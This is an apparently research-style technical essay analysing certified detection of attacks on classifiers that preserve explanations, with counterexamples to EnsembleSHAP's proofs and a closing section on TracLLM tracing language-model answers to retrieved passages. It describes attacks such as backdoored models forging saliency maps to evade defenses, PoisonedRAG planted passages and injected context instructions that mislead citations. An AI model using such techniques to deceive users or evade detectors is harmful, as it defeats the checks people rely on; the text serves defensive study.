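Here S is the share of subsets that contain two particular words, which is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or 0.038. The guarantee therefore starts at a gap of about 0.077.

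To flip the label, the attacker has to win at least half the gap in votes, and all of them count toward the changed word's score. Any other word can gain from at most 3.8% of the subsets. If half the gap is more than that, no other word can match the changed word's score.

| Gap between the labels | Example of votes | What is certain |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.077 | 53% to 47% | nothing |
| 0.077 to 0.25 | 58% to 42% | if the label flips, the changed word comes first |
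| 0.25 to 0.40 | 66% to 34% | the label can't flip, because the scores are equal |
| above 0.40 | 75% to 25% | the label can't flip, whatever the scores |

Levine and Feizi's limit of 0.40 uses only the vote shares. Equal scores lower it to 0.25. When the vote is 62.5% to 37.5%, the losing label already has 37.5% of the votes from the subsets that contain the changed word. The attacker can win only the other 62.5% of those subsets, or 12.5% of all subsets, which is exactly half the gap. The theorem is still true between 0.25 and 0.40, but it has no practical meaning there because no attack succeeds.

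The useful range is narrower when the scores come from a sample. Wang and Jia use cautious bounds that hold for all words at once with 99% confidence. For certified detection on text, they use 10,000 subsets, and each word appears in about 2,000 of them. A guarantee would then require an observed gap of roughly 0.14, even if all observed scores were equal. With 1,000 subsets, the observed gap would have to exceed 0.25, and a true gap that large already makes a flip impossible.

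### Where the proof fails with three or more labels

In step 2, Wang and Jia assume that the new label gains votes worth at least half the gap. This is true with two labels, because every vote the old label loses goes to the new one. With more labels, the attacker can spread the old label's lost votes among the remaining labels, so the new label can win without gaining any votes.

The following counterexample is not in their paper. Suppose a news item has 100 words and the classifier uses subsets of 20 words. One word is strong evidence for "Business", and the attacker replaces it. The word is in 20% of the subsets, so only those subsets' votes can change.

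| Label | All votes, before | All votes, after | Votes from subsets with the word, before | Votes from subsets with the word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | 25.8% | 72% | 1% |
| World | 26% | 25.9% | 26% | 25.5% |
| Sports | 17% | 24.15% | 1% | 36.75% |
| Sci/Tech | 17% | 24.15% | 1% | 36.75% |

The label changes from "Business" to "World", although "World" loses votes. The changed word's score for "World" falls from 0.00260 to 0.00255. The other 99 words average 0.00259, so at least one of them scores higher than the changed word. If the lost votes are spread evenly over the other words, the changed word ranks last.

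The theorem guarantees that it comes first. If every word starts with the same "World" score, the gap of 0.14 between "Business" and "World" is above the threshold of 0.077. The condition also holds for "Sports" and "Sci/Tech" if the other 99 words have about equal scores for those labels. So the theorem is false as stated for more than two labels.

An attacker might well produce such a case unintentionally. Replacing the words that support the correct label is a natural way to change a prediction, and the votes that label loses need not all go to the same incorrect label.

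### Ranking by the difference between two labels

The attack lowers the changed word's score for the old label, "Business", from 0.0072 to 0.0001. One can therefore look for the changed word by ranking all the words by their score for the new label minus their score for the old one. After the attack, this difference is 0.00255 − 0.0001 = 0.00245 for the changed word and averages about zero for the others. If the others are all close to that average, the changed word ranks first by a wide margin.

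This ranking also allows a valid proof for one changed feature and any number of labels. To flip the label, the attacker must close the whole gap between the two labels by adding votes to one or removing votes from the other. Every vote that changes comes from a subset with the changed feature, so that feature's difference rises by at least Δ/k. A subset changes the difference by at most 2, when its vote moves directly from the old label to the new one. An unchanged feature's difference therefore rises by at most 2S/k. If all features start with the same difference, the changed one must rank first once Δ exceeds 2S. In the example with 100 words, this threshold is again 0.077.

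The starting differences are usually unequal, and a word that supported the old label starts lower. In the news example, the changed word starts at −0.0046 and the others average −0.0014. The worst-case calculation guarantees the changed word a difference of at least 0.0024, but another word could reach 0.0025. The proof therefore narrowly fails to guarantee the ranking, although the ranking works in this example.

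A user who receives only the attacked text doesn't know the old label. In the example it is the runner-up, with 25.8% of the votes, but it could rank lower. The software could make a separate list for each possible old label without running the classifier again, but with 100 labels the user would have 99 lists to read. With two labels there is only one list, and it has the same order as EnsembleSHAP's because each word's two scores add up to 1/d.

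### Several changed words

Even with two labels, step 2 has another problem when the attacker changes more than one word. A subset that contains two changed words counts toward both words' scores. If such a subset switches back to the old label, the new label loses one vote, but the changed words' combined score drops by twice what one vote normally contributes.

Suppose the votes are 55% to 45% in the 100-word text and the attacker changes two words. Both words are in 3.8% of the subsets. If 45% of those subsets voted for the losing label, the attacker can switch these votes to the leading label and make up for the loss by switching votes to the losing label in subsets that contain only one changed word. The prediction flips when the losing label has a net gain of just over 0.05 of the votes. The two words' scores then rise by only about 0.033/k in total, which is less than the proof's minimum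 of 0.05/k.

The condition can be corrected by subtracting the largest share of the votes that such subsets can take away. For two changed words with equal starting scores, at least one ranks first under the original condition when the gap is above 0.28. Subtracting 0.038 raises this threshold to 0.36. The correction grows with the number of changed words, because more subsets then contain several of them. For three words, it is up to 0.108 of the votes.

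### Longer lists

The theorem's second condition fails even with two labels and one changed word. Every subset with the changed word has k − 1 other words, so the other words' total gain is k − 1 times the changed word's own gain. Wang and Jia use this total as a limit on the gain of the unchanged words on the list alone, but those words can gain more than the total if the unchanged words off the list lose.

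The second condition can be wrong in the 100-word text with equal starting scores, where it places the changed word in the top 20 for any positive gap. Suppose the old label leads by 50.5% to 49.5% before the change, with the votes evenly spread over the subsets. For any choice of 20 unchanged words, the attacker's word could make a subset that includes it vote for the new label whenever the subset also contains at least five of the 20, and in 80% of cases when it contains exactly four. The other subsets that include the changed word would vote for the old label. The new label then wins with 50.01% of the votes. The changed word scores 0.00521 and each of the 20 others scores 0.00531, so the changed word is not in the top 20.

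This counterexample needs a very close vote and an unusual classifier, but the theorem is meant to hold for every classifier. When the attacker changes one word, the problem arises only if the list is at least as long as a subset. On SST-2, a typical sentence has about 21 words and a subset has about four, so a list of four or five words is long enough.

### What the published detection rates are worth

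For images, Wang and Jia treated each patch of 14 by 14 pixels as a feature. Their classifier was DINO, an image network, which they had trained further. They used 10,000 random subsets, each with 95% of the patches removed, and the explanation listed the top 5% of the patches. The table gives the average certified detection rate when the attacker may change up to one, three or five patches.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy on clean images | One patch | Three patches | Five patches |
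|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ImageNette | 10 | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A rate of 0.84 for five patches means the list is supposed to include at least 4.2 of them on average. All nine rates rely on the false step, since their datasets each have at least ten labels. The rates for AG News, which has four labels, also rely on it.

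SST-2 and IMDb have only two labels, so their rates for one changed word are sound wherever the first condition provides the guarantee. The rates for two or three changed words need the correction for subsets that contain more than one changed word. On all three text datasets, the certified rate rose when the explanation listed more words or the classifier masked more of the text or used more subsets, and fell when the attacker could change more words.

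The proof assumes that an attack raises the new label's votes, but a certificate also has to cover attacks that don't. The errors still don't show that EnsembleSHAP often misses changed features. An actual attack may well fit the assumption, and the experiments with synonyms and trigger words don't depend on the theorem.

Even with a correct proof, the averages would be hard to interpret. Wang and Jia average over the test set, and their formula can give a high rate to an input whose label no attacker within the limit can flip. With 95% of the patches removed, one changed patch can't flip the label if the gap is above about 0.10. For three and five changed patches, the thresholds are about 0.29 and 0.46. Such inputs need no detection, but they meet the theorem's condition most easily, because a larger gap makes the label harder to flip and the condition easier to meet.

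There are probably many inputs of this kind. *MaskPure* (2024) gives results for Zeng and colleagues' method on AG News with 80% of the words masked, the same share Wang and Jia use. The classifier was 92% accurate, and for more than half of the texts, no change to three words could make the label wrong. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because the certificates in both papers approximate one term of the bound by the label's overall share of the votes. If the figure is roughly right, a guarantee about three changed words has no practical meaning for most of these texts.

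The inputs without a guarantee tend to be those with close votes, whose labels are also the easiest to flip. Wang and Jia don't report the detection rate among inputs whose label an attacker can change, which would be a more useful figure.

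## What would a guarantee for general models have to contain?

To stop explanation-preserving attacks on an arbitrary model, a defender needs a check that works on the input they receive. The check takes that input, its predicted label and its explanation, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Two things have to hold:

- For every clean input x and every x′ within the attacker's limit with F(x′) ≠ F(x), the check raises an alarm on x′.
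- On clean inputs, the check raises an alarm with probability at most α.

Each condition is trivial without the other, because a check could always raise an alarm or never raise one.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. "A good film" and "a bad film" are both ordinary reviews, and they differ in one word. If the attacker may change one word, the check must raise an alarm on both, since either could have been made from the other. So α can't be lower than the share of clean inputs that lie within the attacker's limit of a clean input with a different label. This share may be large for short texts, but it is probably close to zero for photographs when the attacker may add only faint noise, because two natural photographs are rarely that similar.

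A label certificate already provides such a check without any explanation. The check raises an alarm whenever it can't certify the label of the received input up to the attacker's limit. A valid certificate would mean that no clean input within that limit has a different label. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified correct label for 49% of photographs at radius 0.5, so this check would raise false alarms on up to 51% of clean photographs. That is far too many for most uses. A check that uses explanations should improve on this by raising fewer false alarms or by also showing what the attacker changed.

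### Doing without the clean input

A proof needs some link between the model's output and its explanation. The half-margin bound of Boopathy and colleagues relies on completeness for this link, and the proof for Wang and Jia's scores relies on counting votes.

Both results start from the clean input, which the defender doesn't have. For the half-margin bound, the defender can also compute a minimum discrepancy from the received label's lead over the runner-up. But measuring the actual discrepancy between the maps still requires the clean image, and a defender who had it could compare the two labels directly, so comparing the maps adds nothing to detecting a changed label.

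For classifiers that vote over random subsets of features, a short argument that is not in Wang and Jia's paper works without the clean input. Suppose the attacker changed one feature, and each subset holds k of the d features. Label y′ leads another label y by Δ′ on the received input. For each feature i, let gᵢ be the share of all subsets that contain i and vote for y′, minus the share that contain i and vote for y. Then gᵢ is k times the difference between feature i's EnsembleSHAP scores for y′ and y.

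If i is the changed feature, restoring it affects only the subsets that contain it, which make up k/d of the total. At worst for y′, all of them would then vote for y, and the lead would fall by gᵢ + k/d. If y won on the clean input, the lead must fall by at least Δ′, so

gᵢ ≥ Δ′ − k/d.

A feature is a suspect if it satisfies this inequality for at least one label y. The changed feature is always a suspect, however many labels there are. If there are no suspects, no change to a single feature can have flipped the label.

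Suppose a text has 100 words, the subsets have 20 words each, there are two labels, and the received vote is 65% to 35%. The lead is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10. A word is a suspect only if at least 75% of the subsets that contain it vote for the winner, so an average word, at 65%, is not a suspect. At 60% to 40%, the threshold drops to zero and most words are probably suspects. An attacker who wins narrowly therefore leaves a long list of suspects. The false alarm rate is also high, since every clean text with a lead of 0.25 or less has at least one suspect.

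The argument extends to several changed words if one tests sets of words. A text of 100 words has 161,700 sets of three, which is manageable, but about 75 million sets of five. All of this assumes exact vote shares, so a practical version would need to allow for sampling error.

### Raising an alarm and naming the changes

Every input has a list of top features, so Wang and Jia's list cannot by itself signal an attack. To limit false alarms, a developer can choose any measure of suspicion, such as the top feature's lead over the next one, and compute it for 999 clean inputs. If the check raises an alarm only above the 950th smallest value, a new clean input from the same source has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. It is harder to prove that every attack that flips the label pushes the measure above this threshold. The SHAP-based detectors from 2019 and 2020 had high measured accuracy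 but no such proof.

Listing the changed features is useful only if most features are unchanged. In Wang and Jia's image experiments, the list held 5% of the patches, so a random list would include 5% of the changed patches on average. A guarantee that the list includes 84% of them would be informative if its proof were valid. But if the attacker shifts every color value in a photograph by one brightness level, any list consists entirely of changed values. Against such dense changes, a guarantee can cover detecting the attack, or perhaps locating the region where most of the change occurred, but not listing the changed features.

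A guarantee looks most promising for attacks that paste a small patch into a photograph. These attacks change few features, so a list of the changed features is useful. Natural photographs with different labels rarely differ in just one small patch, so there should be few unavoidable false alarms.

### Keeping the model fixed

These proofs assume that the attacker does not change the model. But Lin and colleagues studied how removal-based explanations change when the model does. If two models' outputs differ by at most η on every input, each Shapley value differs by at most 2η, because it is an average of differences between two outputs of the same model.

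The words "on every input" matter because two models can agree on all realistic inputs and still have different SHAP scores. Removing features often creates unrealistic inputs, on which the models may differ. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that modified models' behavior on such inputs to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. If the method instead draws replacement values that fit the remaining features, agreement on realistic inputs is enough for equal scores.

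This is a stability result, so it gives no protection against a poisoned model. A model that outputs the attacker's label for any image with a certain patch may differ from the clean model by almost 1 on those images, and the bound then allows almost any explanation. Noppel showed that forging Grad-CAM maps also lets such models get past SentiNet and Februus, two defenses that use the maps to find the patch. He knew of no in-depth work on detecting models with manipulated explanations.

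Voting might help here too, though this is only a proposal for now. Wang and Jia cite work that certifies labels against poisoned training data by taking a vote among many models, each trained on a random sample of the data. Changing one training example affects only the models trained on it, so the argument about suspects should also apply here, with training examples in place of words.

### Samples and confidence

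Wang and Jia ran BERT 10,000 times to certify detection on a single text. Computing the certificate from the resulting votes took only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. In simulations where each subset held a fixed share of the features, they could certify more when the input had fewer features, because the permitted error is then split among fewer scores. This favors scoring sentences or passages instead of single words. For jailbreak prompts averaging 372 words, they treated every ten words as one feature and needed only 200 samples, but they measured faithfulness there and certified nothing.

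Wang and Jia state a confidence of 99%, but their proof supports only 97.5% when there are two labels. Their formulas allow a 1% chance of error for the lower bounds on the scores, another 1% for the upper bounds, and 0.5% for the vote shares. Slightly wider bounds would fix this and should have little effect on the certified detection rate, which hardly depended on the confidence level in their tests.

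### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

Some limits apply to attributions in general, even without an attacker. The most relevant one for explanation-preserving attacks comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers attributions that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of the individual features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

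Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 10. By completeness, the score must be f(10) − f(0). Compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Slope at 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at 9, then falls | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at 9, then falls | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two models have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The third model has a score of zero even though its output is sensitive to the feature.

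Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose a test uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviors a model has near an input. If the test detects one behavior at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, then it is wrong at least 90% of the time for some model with the other behavior. In the worst case, it does no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighborhood in question.

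The result is about the worst case, but experiments on eight datasets agreed with it. For trained neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

Whether a small change to a feature would flip the label depends on this kind of local behavior, so for general networks, a check that uses only a complete and linear attribution of the received input can't answer that question reliably. It needs further information, such as a label certificate, a restriction on the model, or more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times near the input. The list of suspects works because the model is restricted to a vote over random subsets, where one feature can affect only k/d of the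 votes. The theorem doesn't contradict the half-margin bound either, since that bound compares explanations of two inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. Its positive result for scores assigned to groups of features is another reason to consider whole passages.

### Limits on stability

The other two results concern stability. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies *recourse*, which means telling people how to change a decision. An attribution provides recourse if the person can achieve the desired improvement by moving the input at most a distance δ in the direction of its scores. For any δ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution can both provide recourse wherever it is possible and change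 continuously with the input. The result requires only mild assumptions. The person's goal must depend only on the model's output before and after the change, it must be achievable for some outputs but not already met, and the person must be able to move along a line longer than δ.

For example, let f(x) = x², and suppose the person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2 in either direction. Moving left works if x is at most 0.75, and moving right works if x is at least −0.75. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though both would work.

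Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing all directions that work instead of choosing one. They also prove that the conflict disappears if the person wants a particular label and the inputs with that label form a convex region. The explanation can then point to the nearest such input.

The theorem doesn't rule out every stability certificate. In the example, an attribution of −0.01 for negative x and 0.01 otherwise always provides recourse and never changes by more than 0.02, so it would satisfy a certificate with that tolerance, but not one that compares only the directions of the explanations. The theorem also doesn't prevent detection of attacks that keep the explanation, because detection doesn't require continuity. A jump in the explanation where the label changes would help the defender.

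*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) argues that making an explanation more stable can make it less faithful to the model, and proves this for SmoothGrad. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x) has slope 0 at x = −0.1, but averaging the slope over Gaussian noise gives 0.34 with σ = 0.25 and 0.46 with σ = 1. More noise makes the averaged slope change more gradually with x, but here it also moves the average further from the true slope.

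Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. According to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an explanation much more sensitive than its model must be unfaithful at some nearby inputs, so making it more stable can also make it more faithful. Tan and Tian also proved that explanations of a robust model are robust without extra measures. Their trade-off, too, restricts stability certificates rather than detection, but it still matters to a defender who plans to use smoothing.

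### Smoothing a complete attribution

The averaged slope of 0.34 is wrong for the original function but is the exact slope of the averaged function, so the conflict in this example disappears if the developer also uses the averaged function for predictions.

Completeness carries over in the same way. Suppose the developer averages each label's score over noisy copies of the input and predicts the label with the highest average. They also average the integrated gradients over the same copies, using the same baseline for all of them. On each copy, the integrated gradients add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline, so their averages add up to the averaged output minus the baseline output. The half-margin bound requires only this, so it holds for the averaged model, even with a finite sample of copies, as long as the developer uses that sample for both the label and the explanation.

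Smoothing also certifies the label. If σ = 0.25 and two labels have averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an attacker must move the input by at least 0.21 to flip the label. When the label flips, the two-label discrepancy is at least 0.3. The distance of 0.21 assumes that the averaged probabilities are exact.

This much follows from known proofs, and it covers dense changes to the input of any network for which integrated gradients are complete. But the discrepancy is still measured against a clean input that the defender doesn't have. Smoothing doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified either. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to a smoothed model, which can't have the sharp corners the proof uses, but rounded versions of the first two models in the table could still have the same score and opposite slopes. To turn this approach into an alarm, someone would have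 to find a condition on the received input that must fail whenever the label has been flipped, and show that it rarely fails for clean inputs.

The computation is substantial as well. With 100 noisy copies, integrated gradients would take 2,000 to 30,000 gradient evaluations for each label.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

Language models often answer questions from a *context*, such as documents that a search system has retrieved. An attacker who plants a false document there changes only a few passages, so sparse changes are a natural assumption here. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the passages that contributed most to an answer. Wang and co-author Jia also wrote the EnsembleSHAP paper.

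To list five passages out of 200, the method starts with ten groups of 20. It scores each group by its effect on the probability of the answer, keeps the best five, splits each in half, and repeats this until each group is a single passage. It therefore never computes Shapley values for more than about ten groups at a time.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the scores are averaged. Suppose the answer is "Alice is taller than Charlie". The passage "Alice is taller than Bob" supports this answer only if "Bob is taller than Charlie" is already present, so its average contribution over all orders of adding passages understates its importance. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%.

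In one test, the method found 89% of the malicious passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had inserted. It also identified the joke comment that had led Google's AI search summaries to recommend glue for pizza. A simpler method that removes one passage at a time may miss two passages that both support an answer, because removing either one changes little. Asking the model to cite its sources is also simpler, but it is unreliable because malicious instructions in the context can make the model cite the wrong ones.

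TracLLM also comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, its Shapley version identifies the passages that led to the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that controlling the answer while evading the method "can be non-trivial" for an attacker. This is a weaker claim than a certificate that covers every attack within a limit. Like EnsembleSHAP, TracLLM always returns a list, so it doesn't raise an alarm. That is no problem for its main security use, investigating an answer after someone has noticed that it is wrong. A guarantee for such investigations wouldn't need to limit false alarms.

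Voting over subsets of passages could provide a guarantee, though this is again a proposal. With ten passages and subsets of three, there are only 120 subsets, so the votes can be counted exactly. Suppose one genuine passage contains the correct answer and one planted passage contains a false one. The model gives the false answer whenever it sees the planted passage, the correct answer when it sees only the genuine one, and otherwise no answer. The false answer wins by 36 votes to 28. The planted passage correctly ranks first, with a gᵢ of 0.30, compared with 0.01 for each irrelevant passage and −0.17 for the genuine one. But all ten values are above the threshold of −0.23, so the proof can't rule out any of the passages as suspects.

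Voting would also make some correct answers harder to find. If an answer requires two particular passages, as in the example with Alice and Charlie, only 8 of the 120 subsets contain both. The system would need a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same answer.

Even a perfect method could only identify the passage that changed the answer, so someone would still have to judge whether that passage is true. If a film's release date changes, for example, a new article with the correct date should change the answer, and the method would flag that article just as it would flag a planted one.
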